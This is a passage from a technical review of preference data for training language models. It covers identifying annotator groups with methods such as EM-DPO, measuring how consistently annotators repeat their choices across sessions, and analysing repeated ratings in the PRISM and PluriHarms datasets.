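Chidambaram and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding groups and training a model for each. EM-DPO combines DPO with expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures when nobody knows who belongs to which group. It starts with K copies of a language model and equal group shares, then repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, estimate the probability of belonging to each group. This is proportional to the group's share multiplied by the probabilities that the group's model assigns to all of that annotator's choices.
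2. Set each group's share to the average of these probabilities, and retrain each model with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that group.

For example, if one model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their product is 0.336. If the other gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.1. If the two groups have equal shares of the annotators, this annotator belongs to the first group with probability 0.336/0.436, or 77%. The first step depends on which choices came from the same person, so the algorithm works best on data that link each choice to an annotator.

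To test three-way choices, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each had one of three personalities and made one choice between phrases from a personality dataset. Two of the personalities, each with 30% of users, were exact opposites. With two phrases to choose from, EM-DPO predicted the choices of these two groups with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy, close to guessing. With three phrases, it reached 58.4% for both. Models trained on the true group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so most of the possible improvement was still missing. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% with two phrases to 63.4% with three, and ordinary DPO, which doesn't use groups, did better than both at 66.6%. Identifiability means that unlimited data would be enough to identify the groups, but training on limited data may still fail to find them. Chidambaram and colleagues also acknowledge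 that expectation–maximization is sensitive to its starting point.

A second experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions for each of 1,500 simulated training users. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The simulation gives every simulated Mexican an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, to match the national poll. Real Mexicans who oppose it would presumably give the same answer if asked again. The simulation therefore turns disagreement between people in one country into inconsistency within each simulated person.

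### The average annotator and the spread around it

A developer may not need the whole distribution. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out which summaries of a population a developer can learn as each person answers more questions. They also use linear utility, with each annotator's weights forming a vector θ of length 1. In the main version of their model, annotators always pick the response with the higher utility. They also assume rich queries, meaning that the developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction in feature space.

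One comparison per person then identifies the average θ. Each annotator sees a random comparison, where q is the features of the first response minus those of the second. We record q if the annotator picks the first response and zero otherwise. For one annotator, the average of these records over all directions of q is a known constant times θ, because the components at right angles to θ cancel by symmetry. Averaging over annotators gives the same constant times the average θ. The average θ is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, and the number of annotators required grows only in proportion to the number of features. Without such assumptions, one comparison per person can leave even the ranking by average utility undetermined.

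One comparison doesn't identify the second moment, which measures the spread of utilities around the average. Ge and colleagues show this with the same kind of opposed camps, half near θ and half near −θ. A response that one camp loves and the other hates has the same average utility as one that leaves everyone indifferent, so a developer who wants to avoid divisive answers needs to tell the two responses apart.

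Two comparisons by the same person are enough to determine the second moment and even the entire distribution. A single comparison already determines all the odd moments. Any even moment is an average of products of two terms of odd degree, as in θ₁⁴ = θ₁³ × θ₁. The first comparison gives an estimate of one term, and the second gives an estimate of the other. Multiplying these estimates works only because both answers come from the same θ.

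Learning the high moments this way takes many annotators. With k comparisons per person, the bound on the number of annotators needed for the kth moment grows with the number of features d as d to the power k/2 (rounded up). With two comparisons per person, it grows as (d + 1)³ᵏ⁺². For the fourth moment and ten features, those factors are 100 and nearly 400 trillion. They come from upper bounds, so fewer annotators might be enough, but a developer would probably stop at the second moment.

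Ge and colleagues also prove that a single graded answer can identify the whole distribution. The annotator reports whether the first response is better by more than some threshold, and almost any threshold works. This method would use the grading that developers usually throw away. However, it assumes that everyone means the same thing by "much better". If some annotators use strong labels freely and others rarely do, that difference in labeling will appear in the model as a difference in taste.

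### Repeating one pair

All these results pool information across different responses by assuming a formula for rewards and choices. Repeats on one pair don't need that formula. Suppose an annotator with choice probability p labels the same pair n times, with independent answers. Across the population, the chance of picking the first response exactly x times is

C(n, x) × E[pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

where C(n, x) counts the possible orders. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of p up to n. As *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) explains, the data therefore determine the first n moments of p and nothing beyond them. One label gives the mean and two give the variance as well, which is why the repeat identity works.

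If the population consists of K groups, each with its own p, there are 2K − 1 unknowns: K probabilities and K − 1 free shares. With n labels per annotator, the n + 1 possible counts give n independent equations, since their probabilities add up to 1, so each annotator must label the pair at least 2K − 1 times. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits Henry Teicher with proving in 1961 that this is also enough. Two groups need three labels from each annotator, and five groups need nine.

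Distinguishing world C from the other population with the same mean and variance requires a third label from each annotator. With three labels, 21.6% of annotators in world C pick the first response exactly twice, compared with 16.9% in the other population. A few hundred annotators would be enough to see the difference.

More detailed answers reduce the number of answers needed from each person. By the bound in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022), three answers per person, instead of nine, can be enough to identify five groups, provided that no group's pattern of answers is a combination of the other groups' patterns. A choice between two responses can't meet that condition with more than two groups, because each group's pattern is a single number. Rankings of four responses can, because there are 24 possible orders.

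Other goals need fewer labels than finding the groups does. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank chatbots by average utility when users differ. They show that the number of labels per user and task has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right. The reason is that a Bradley–Terry reward gap can be written as a series in p:

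log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Each extra label makes one more term available, and the terms shrink quickly unless p is close to 0 or 1. For a true gap of 1, where p is 0.73, one label recovers 46% of the gap on average, three recover 82% and five recover 93%. But public voting sites collect fewer labels than this from each user. Aiyer and Shao cite an early Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three per user, and those votes were spread over different prompts.

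Aiyer and Shao's method also requires knowing how noisy people's choices are, and they assume one known noise level for everyone. Repeated comparisons can show that an annotator chooses one response with probability p = 0.73, but this could mean a mild preference with little noise or a strong preference with a lot of it.

### A group of people or a recurring state

The results differ because they start from different data and different assumptions:

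| Result | Labels from each annotator | Assumed tastes | Within-person noise | What the data identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One comparison, with all pairs of at least five responses covered | Exactly two groups | Assumed Bradley–Terry | Both groups and their shares, with rare exceptions |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One comparison | Any distribution of linear weights | Assumed Bradley–Terry | Not the distribution |
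| Fox and colleagues | One choice among three or more responses | Linear weights, unrelated to the responses shown | Assumed logit | The whole distribution |
| Ge and colleagues | One comparison | Linear weights of length 1, with rich queries | Assumed absent or of known form | The average weights, not the second moment |
| Ge and colleagues | Two comparisons | Same | Same | The whole distribution |
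| Binomial mixtures | n labels on the same pair | None for the moments; K groups for the full distribution | Measured, if answers are independent | The first n moments of p; all K groups if n ≥ 2K − 1 |

None of the results based on one label per person can show whether a "group" consists of people. In the first example, half the annotators always liked length and half never cared about it. Suppose instead that every annotator likes length on half of all occasions, perhaps when they have time to read, and doesn't care about it on the others. The vote shares are again 69%, 69% and 74%. Adding more responses or more annotators doesn't help, because each label is a draw from the same mixture in both cases. The algebra recovers two sets of rewards and a share w, but w could be a share of people or a share of each person's time. In the second case, if a developer built a chatbot for each "group"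 and permanently assigned each person to one, it would suit them only half the time.

Three-way choices and full rankings have the same limitation when each person gives only one, since a single state can shape the whole answer. Linking several labels to the same person helps only if the person's state changes between them. If each annotator makes both of Ge and colleagues' comparisons in one sitting, the estimated spread includes temporary differences as well as lasting ones. If the comparisons are weeks apart and the states are unrelated, the same calculation gives the spread in people's average weights. A developer could therefore estimate the temporary part by collecting data both ways and comparing the results. EM-DPO may likewise sort people by how they felt that day if all of each annotator's labels come from one sitting.

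The assumption about noise can also make identical annotators appear to disagree. For example, a developer might use the error-free version of Ge and colleagues' model to analyse votes from identical annotators who choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, with three features and comparisons of length 1. The average θ should have length 1, since everyone has the same weights, but the paper's formulas give an estimate with a length of about 0.32. In that model, such a short length means that people's tastes point in widely different directions. Ge and colleagues extend their results to noisy annotators, but the developer has to supply the curve that links utility to choice.

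Single comparisons can't supply that curve, because a change in the noise can have the same effect on the votes as a change in the population. If everyone has the same weights but is twice as noisy on half of all occasions, the votes match those of a population in which half the people have weights half as large. Of the designs in the table, only repeats on the same pair measure how much one person's answers vary, and they capture the effect of changes in that person's state only if enough time passes between them.

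## Asking the same people again three days later

Researchers rarely ask people to choose between the same two chatbot answers on separate days. A team from Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities did so with only ten people for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper about whether people like chatbots to use what they know about their users. The team used the retest mainly to decide which labels to trust, but it is still one of the few direct measurements of how often people change their choice when the pair stays the same.

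### Ten people and 75 repeats

Participants in the main study supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and described recent events in their lives. For each question, one of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote two answers, one with access to nine stored facts about the participant and one without. The participant saw the answers side by side, labelled A and B, and rated one "much better" or "slightly better", or both "about the same". The only instruction was to judge which answer they would prefer to receive.

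Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The team counted a repeat as consistent if the participant preferred the same answer both times, even if they switched between "much better" and "slightly better".

| First choice | Same side on repeat | Rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–77% |
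| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 61–87% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–79% |

The ranges in the last column come from the usual formula for a proportion, which gives the overall rate a margin of 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32/75), or about 11 points. The formula treats the 75 repeats as independent, but each person contributed seven or eight on average. If some people are more consistent than others, the true margin is wider. A correlation of 0.1 between one person's repeats would widen it to about 14 points.

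The retest is too small to establish that people stick to strong preferences more than to slight ones, because the 15-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 22 points. Such a difference is plausible, though, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts it if a slight preference reflects a smaller reward gap.

If all the pairs were alike, a 68% match rate would mean that people chose the answer they generally prefer with probability 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rate would also be 68% if people had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest.

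Some of the 24 mismatches may have been ties rather than reversals. All 75 first choices were for A or B, so a repeat answer of "about the same" would have counted as a mismatch. In the full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If half the mismatches were ties and a coin toss had settled them, the match rate would have been about 76%.

### What the team did with the result

Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the team trained and tested its reward model only on pairs that participants had called "much better". That left 291 of the dataset's 673 strict preferences. The evidence for dropping the others is thin, given the 22-point margin. Dropping them also doesn't remove all the inconsistency, since participants failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. Strong preferences made up 61% of the retest but 43% of the strict preferences in the dataset. If the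 retest had matched the dataset's proportions, the overall match rate would have been about 65%.

The reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, which the team describes as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. But the highest accuracy a model could reach may be above the retest rate, because a retest compares two inconsistent answers, whereas a model's prediction can be free of momentary noise. If people chose their generally preferred answer with probability 0.846 on every pair, two answers would match 73.9% of the time, but a model that always predicted the preferred answer would be right 84.6% of the time. If people instead had a firm preference on 48% of pairs and chose at random on the others, the retest rate would again be 73.9%, and no model could exceed it. The highest possible accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 74% to 85%, even before allowing for the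 small sample. On the quarter of pairs where the model was most confident, it was right 88.8% of the time, which suggests that people are much firmer on some pairs than on others.

The retest can't separate inconsistency from disagreement between people, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else labelled the same pairs. There is therefore no D_diff to compare with the rate at which people contradicted themselves. Because the retest used only one gap, three days, it also can't show whether people changed their choices because their state had changed or because they were nearly indifferent all along.

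### Two weeks apart on other tasks

In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology for papers that report how often annotators agree with themselves. They found 56 out of more than 80,000, which is the count Harvey and colleagues cited. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. None treated an annotator's inconsistency as potentially informative in itself, rather than just a sign of poor quality.

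Abercrombie and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. They used 50 texts from each of four datasets, choosing ones the original annotators had disagreed on. The crowdworkers judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). Thirty people began the first task, and 16 completed both rounds of all four.

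The repeat identity also works for this data, which consists of categories rather than preferences. With more than two categories, the gap between the two disagreement rates is the sum, over all categories, of the variance across people in the chance of choosing each category. The last column below divides that gap by the total disagreement between people.

| Task | Options | Agreement between people | Self-agreement | Gap | Stable share of disagreement |
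|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 points | 19% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 points | 15% |
| Entailment | 3 | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 points | 34% |
| Anaphora | 2 | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 points | 18% |
| All four | | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 points | 23% |

On this calculation, more than three quarters of the disagreement between people could be expected from their inconsistency with themselves. The share that reflects stable differences between people is largest in entailment, which researchers often treat as an objective task. These figures apply only to texts that had already caused disagreement, and some of the inconsistency may be due to inattention. But even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so the inconsistency wasn't confined to a few careless people.

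Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to diagnose individual texts by combining the two kinds of agreement. If people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, the text would be subjective. If they also disagreed with themselves, it would be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers labelled the texts subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and a third helped to settle their differences. Their labels had no significant relation to the agreement rates. This could mean that the idea is wrong, but the test was weak. The two researchers barely agreed with each other, with a kappa as low as 0.02 for anaphora. The agreement rates for single texts are also imprecise, because 16 repeats give a self-agreement rate a standard error of about 11 points, so an average over many texts is much more reliable than a diagnosis of any one text.

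### Repeats on a rating scale

Self-agreement on a rating scale isn't comparable with self-agreement on a choice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how similar two chatbot answers were. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time in the same session, with the two answers in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeats, 16 received exactly the same rating for overall similarity. In a second round the next day, annotators gave the same rating in 18 of 24 repeats for similarity of form and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning.

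The 16 matches out of 24 (67%) are close to the 68% in the three-day retest, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Someone who clicks at random matches their own earlier rating 20% of the time on the similarity study's five-point scale, and 50% of the time when choosing between two answers, as in the retest. A change from 4 to 5 counted as a mismatch in the similarity study, whereas a change from "slightly better" to "much better" didn't count in the retest. All the similarity ratings that changed did so by only one point.

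By contrast, two different annotators were within one point of each other in only 78% to 84% of comparisons. Meaning had the most exact repeats but the lowest agreement between people, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This pattern would fit stable differences in how people judge meaning, but 24 repeats are too few to establish that. A state that lasted for the whole session could also explain the pattern.

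### Separating a passing state from momentary noise

A developer needs repeats both within a session and across sessions to separate the effects of people, states and noise. Let q be the chance that an annotator in their current state picks the first response. It may be 0.9 when they have time to read and 0.3 when they are in a hurry. The annotator's choice probability p is the average of q over all their states.

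Suppose that a state lasts for a whole session, that states in different sessions are unrelated, and that two answers given in the same state are independent. If an annotator labels a pair twice in one session, both answers come from the same q. Averaged over annotators and states, the chance of a contradiction is

D_within = 2E[q] − 2E[q²]

If the labels come from different sessions, the annotator picks the first response with probability q in one session and q′ in the other. Because the states are unrelated, the average of qq′ for that annotator is p². The chance of a contradiction is therefore

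D_across = 2E[p] − 2E[p²]

For two different annotators it is, as before,

D_diff = 2E[p] − 2(E[p])²

The averages of q and p are the same, so subtracting one line from another leaves only differences between squares:

D_diff − D_across = 2Var(p)

D_across − D_within = 2(E[q²] − E[p²]) = 2 × (the average variance of q across one annotator's states)

What remains is D_within, or 2E[q(1 − q)], which is momentary noise. The three parts add up to D_diff. Suppose two people contradict each other 48% of the time, one person contradicts themselves 36% of the time across sessions, and the figure within a session is 20%:

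| Source | Calculation | Amount | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 0.48 − 0.36 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Changing states | 0.36 − 0.20 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Momentary noise | 0.20 | 0.20 | 42% |

A developer who repeated pairs only within a session would compare 0.48 with 0.20 and attribute the whole difference of 0.28, or 58% of the disagreement, to stable differences between people, instead of 25%. If everyone had the same p and only their states differed, D_across would be 0.48, but the developer would still attribute 58% of the disagreement to stable differences when the true share was zero. The developer might then build different chatbots for groups of people who differed only in their mood that day.

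Repeating pairs only across sessions gives the right figure for people but combines states and noise into a single figure of 0.36. Separating them matters because a chatbot may be able to respond to a state, for example by giving a shorter answer to someone in a hurry, but it can't do anything useful about noise.

### True preferences and errors

Psychologists who study choices between gambles have long repeated questions within a session for this purpose. Michael Birnbaum contrasted two accounts of why people contradict themselves. In his own account, a person's true preferences stay fixed during a block of questions but may change before the next one, and the person sometimes makes a random error. In the rival account, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, a person draws at random from a mixture of preferences at every choice.

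If people draw a new preference every time, they should contradict themselves as often within a session as across sessions, so D_within and D_across would be equal. If preferences persist, D_within should be lower. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, report that people reverse fewer choices between two blocks of questions when the blocks are closer together in time, which suggests that preferences change gradually. Defenders of the view that people draw a new preference every time dispute the tests behind that finding.

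A true-and-error model is a special case of the three-part split. Suppose an annotator truly prefers one response during a session and picks the other by mistake with probability e. Then q is always either 1 − e or e, and D_within is 2e(1 − e). In the example above, a D_within of 0.20 means an error rate of about 11%. Without those errors, one person's choices on different days would conflict 27% of the time, and two people's choices would conflict 47%.

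Birnbaum and Wan attribute errors to causes such as misreading a question, forgetting part of it or pressing the wrong button. "Error" may be the wrong word for chatbot comparisons, since an annotator who finds two answers almost equally good isn't making a mistake by choosing differently the second time. The three-part split doesn't need to assume that such changes are errors, because q can take any value between 0 and 1.

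The basic model also assumes that errors are equally likely whichever response a person truly prefers. *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum, 2023) instead uses two error rates per choice, one for each true preference, with data from 220 people who judged each choice four times. Two labels from one session aren't enough to estimate both rates, because the model is again a mixture of two groups, which requires three labels.

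### Generalizability theory

The statistical framework for such designs is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. It treats a score as one draw from many possible measurements, which could have involved a different judge, occasion or question. A first study varies all of these and estimates how much each adds to the variance. Researchers can use these estimates to predict how precise another design would be, such as one with more judges and fewer occasions.

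In preference data, a difference in taste is an interaction between annotator and pair, while the effect of a temporary state is an interaction between annotator, pair and occasion. If each annotator labels a pair only once per session, researchers can't separate the effect of the state from noise, so they need a second label within the same session.

Researchers more often report a simpler statistic, the intraclass correlation. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100, with about nine people rating each text answer. A single person's rating had a reliability of 0.24, while the average of nine had a reliability of 0.74. Because no one rated the same answer twice, we can't tell from the 0.24 whether people had different tastes or were inconsistent.

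*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used binary choices by seven readers on 60 pairs. It defines the reliability of an average as the share of its variance that comes from real differences between pairs "rather than reader noise". But that noise includes any lasting disagreement between the readers. Adding readers makes the average more reliable whether they are inconsistent or firmly divided, so a developer could measure the average of a split population very accurately without knowing about the split.

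### How long to wait

If the gap between sessions is too short, people will still be in the same state and may remember their first answer. In the example above, if half the variance due to states carried over to the second session, D_across would be 0.28 instead of 0.36, and the share attributed to people would rise from 25% to 42%.

There is no standard gap between the first and second rating. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 didn't give enough information to determine the gap. Most of the others repeated items in the same session, and the longest gap was a year. Two papers compared several gaps, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from one week to a month. Both found that people became less consistent as the gap grew. Fading memory and changes in people's states would both produce that result, so it doesn't show which was responsible.

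A very long gap brings a different problem, because people may have changed their minds for good. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly stable (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were much less so (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had designed the labelling scheme. Without repeats a few minutes or days apart, it is impossible to tell whether the expert's interpretation had changed or had always been uncertain.

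A reasonable plan is to repeat some pairs in the same session, some after a few days and some after several weeks. If self-agreement is about the same after several weeks as after a few days, most temporary states have probably passed within a few days. If it keeps falling, some states last longer or people are changing their minds, and repeating pairs only after a few days would overstate the stable differences between people.

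People may also change in the same direction, especially as they gain practice. In *Risky decision making*, a study of gambles, people became much less likely over time to choose an option that was worse by any sensible standard. A developer can check for this by counting changes in each direction, for example from longer to shorter answers and from shorter to longer ones. The two counts should be about equal if annotators vary around stable tendencies, and a clear imbalance means the group as a whole has shifted.

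### Memory and order

Memory probably affects repeats within a session most. Suppose 30% of annotators in the example remember their first answer and give it again. D_within would fall from 0.20 to 0.14, and the developer would attribute 46% of the disagreement to states instead of 33%. But the combined design doesn't use D_within to calculate the estimate for people, which matters most for personalization, so that estimate doesn't change if annotators have forgotten their answers by the next session.

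Putting other questions between the two labels makes it harder for annotators to remember their first answer. *Individual true and error model* (2020) describes the usual design in gambling studies, in which each question appears twice per block, usually with filler questions in between and sometimes with the options in reverse order. In preference labelling, the fillers can be other pairs that annotators have to label anyway.

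A developer can also show annotators their earlier labels and ask whether they still agree with them, as in the VariErr data that Chew and colleagues analysed. *VariErr NLI* (2024) reports that annotators found errors in their own labels for 188 of 500 items. Agreement between annotators rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 after they withdrew the labels they no longer accepted. This is a good way to find mistakes, but it can't replace a blind repeat, because people who see their earlier answer may defend it.

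Response order also affects ratings. Broukhim and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to whichever answer they saw second, in both text and audio. If repeats keep the same order, an annotator who habitually clicks on the left looks consistent. But if the developer reverses the order on every repeat, that annotator contradicts themselves every time, and the habit is hard to tell from noise.

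It is better to reverse the order of the two responses on a random half of the repeats. If 10% of annotators always click on the left and position has no effect on the others, self-agreement will be 10 points lower on the reversed repeats than on the rest, so the difference measures how common the habit is. For a fair comparison between people, two annotators who label the same pair should also see it in the same order half the time.

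### Which pairs to repeat

Repeats are more informative on pairs that divide annotators. When nearly everyone agrees, there is little disagreement to attribute to people, states or noise. For example, if 95% of votes favour one response, D_diff is at most 0.095.

But choosing pairs because their labels conflict distorts the comparison. If three people label a pair and split two to one, two of the three comparisons between them show disagreement, so D_diff on such pairs is 67% by construction. Some of these splits will occur by chance on pairs where most people agree. The developer should therefore estimate D_diff from new annotators rather than from the labels used to select the pairs. To describe the whole dataset, the developer also needs some repeats on randomly chosen pairs.

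Dropout can also bias the results, because people who return may be more careful than those who don't. Only 16 of the 30 people who began the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues finished it. A developer can check for this bias by comparing the two groups' first-round labels, for example how often each group agreed with other annotators.

### New people or more repeats

To estimate how the population would vote, it is always best to ask new people. Suppose 60% of votes in the example above favour the first response. A single vote then has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.06 comes from people, 0.08 from states and 0.10 from noise. These are half the amounts in the earlier table, because a disagreement rate is twice a variance. Asking someone again on another day averages out the variance from states and noise, but not from people. Asking again in the same session averages out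 only the noise.

| Design | Variance of the estimated vote share | Labels needed to match 1,000 single votes |
|---|---|---|
| Each person votes once | 0.24 / number of labels | 1,000 |
| Each person votes on two days | 0.30 / number of labels | 1,250 |
| Each person votes twice in one session | 0.38 / number of labels | about 1,580 |

Repeat labels are worth the extra cost only because labels from new people, however many, can't show why votes conflict, so the developer doesn't have to relabel the whole dataset. In one possible design with 400 pairs, one annotator labels each pair twice in one session and a third time at least a week later, and another annotator labels it once. That takes 1,600 labels, a little over 1% of the number in HelpSteer3-Preference.

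With the rates in the example, and treating the comparisons as independent, this would estimate the part due to people as 0.12, with a margin of about 0.07, and the part due to states as 0.16, with a margin of about 0.06. Both would be clearly above zero, but the share of disagreement due to people could range from about 11% to 39%. Four times as many labels would halve the margins. Spreading the repeats over many annotators, for example 80 people with five pairs each, would also help, because ten people with 40 pairs each would mainly show how consistent those ten are.

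## Repeated ratings in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms

Large preference datasets rarely include planned repeats, but an annotator sometimes rates the same text twice by accident. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM and PluriHarms for such cases. They argue that many ratings don't express a preference, and that developers should check for this before debating how to combine ratings from people who disagree.

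### Where the repeats come from

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to chat with language models and rate each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. In each conversation, participants first rated answers from up to four models, then rated two answers at a time from the model they had scored highest. Kirk and colleagues didn't plan any repeats, but a short message such as "Hello" can get the same reply more than once.

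In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful answer to a prompt, and to rate how harmful that would be from 0 to 100. Every participant rated the same 150 prompts in random order. No prompt appears twice, but some closely resemble each other.

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Identical prompts have a similarity of 1, and the cut-off was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

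| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share | Median annotator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from the medians that typical annotators are routinely inconsistent, not just a few unreliable ones. But of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts and only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator rated two different texts and may have liked one better.

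The appendix gives a second PRISM count at the same cut-off, in which 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why the two counts differ, but the median of 56.4% is much closer to the rate in the larger one. A set that large probably consists mostly of competing answers to the same message, which participants had good reason to score differently.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. By the appendix's figures, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, the annotator scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought annotators should.

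### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, each with its own test and remedy:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Repeat the item in another session | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask about the same thing in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
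| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale | Change the order; look for illogical scores | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, possibly still unsettled | The rating stays stable in all of these tests | Train on it and allow for different views |

A non-attitude is close to a hidden tie, since the annotator has no preference but still has to enter something. A constructed preference depends on the annotator's state, especially on which consideration is on their mind. For constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on experiments in which people chose one option but scored the rejected one higher, or reacted differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

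Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who prefers one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a developer can reasonably train on. But they object that a choice probability alone doesn't show why the answers vary. The annotator may be weighing real considerations differently each time, reacting to irrelevant wording, or answering without any preference.

None of the repeat tests detects an annotator who consistently reads the question in an unusual way. Suppose half the annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and the other half take it to mean emotionally supportive. Given a factual answer and a comforting one, each half will always pick the answer that fits its definition, even if the developer repeats the pair a month later, swaps the order or rephrases the prompt. D_same is 0 and D_diff is 0.5, which is the largest stable disagreement possible. But the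 annotators might all want the same answer from a chatbot and disagree only about what "helpful" means.

Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. To detect it, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and testing for differential item functioning. This occurs when people from different groups answer an item differently despite being alike on what the test is meant to measure. A developer can also replace a broad criterion with narrower questions, such as ones about accuracy and completeness.

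### No opinion or a vague question

The idea of a non-attitude comes from opinion research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side two years later, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The result would be the same if 30% of people had firm opinions and 70% answered at random. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have been less correlated than answers two years apart, but the two correlations were typically about equal. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues.

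Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed inconsistent answers to the questions instead. In his model, vague questions and answer categories add error to what people report. His estimate of this error accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. Ghafouri and colleagues build on Converse but don't discuss Achen's reply, although their category of measurement artifacts could include faulty questions.

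Zaller and Feldman (1992) note that two rounds of answers can't separate a systematic change of attitude from random fluctuation, but that studies with three and five rounds suggest almost all the instability is random. This counts against the idea that people changed their minds. It doesn't show whether Converse or Achen is right, because people may answer unpredictably both when they have no opinion and when they have one but the question is vague.

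Political scientists still disagree about why people's survey answers change. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* revisits the question, and PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* reports that neither explanation held up. The 23% flip rate was almost the same as in a 1948 study of voters, where about 22% changed their reported choice within a month.

The two explanations call for different remedies. A developer can drop the labels if annotators have no preference, but if the question is vague, that would discard real opinions, and it would be better to rewrite the question. Repeating the same question can't show which remedy is right, but a developer could ask some annotators a clearer question and check whether their self-agreement rises.

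### The 44 identical answers

For their strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once. They found 44 cases where the scores were at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. They then read and classified each case, considering the type of content, the answer's quality, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

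| Type | Cases | Share | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | 2% | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

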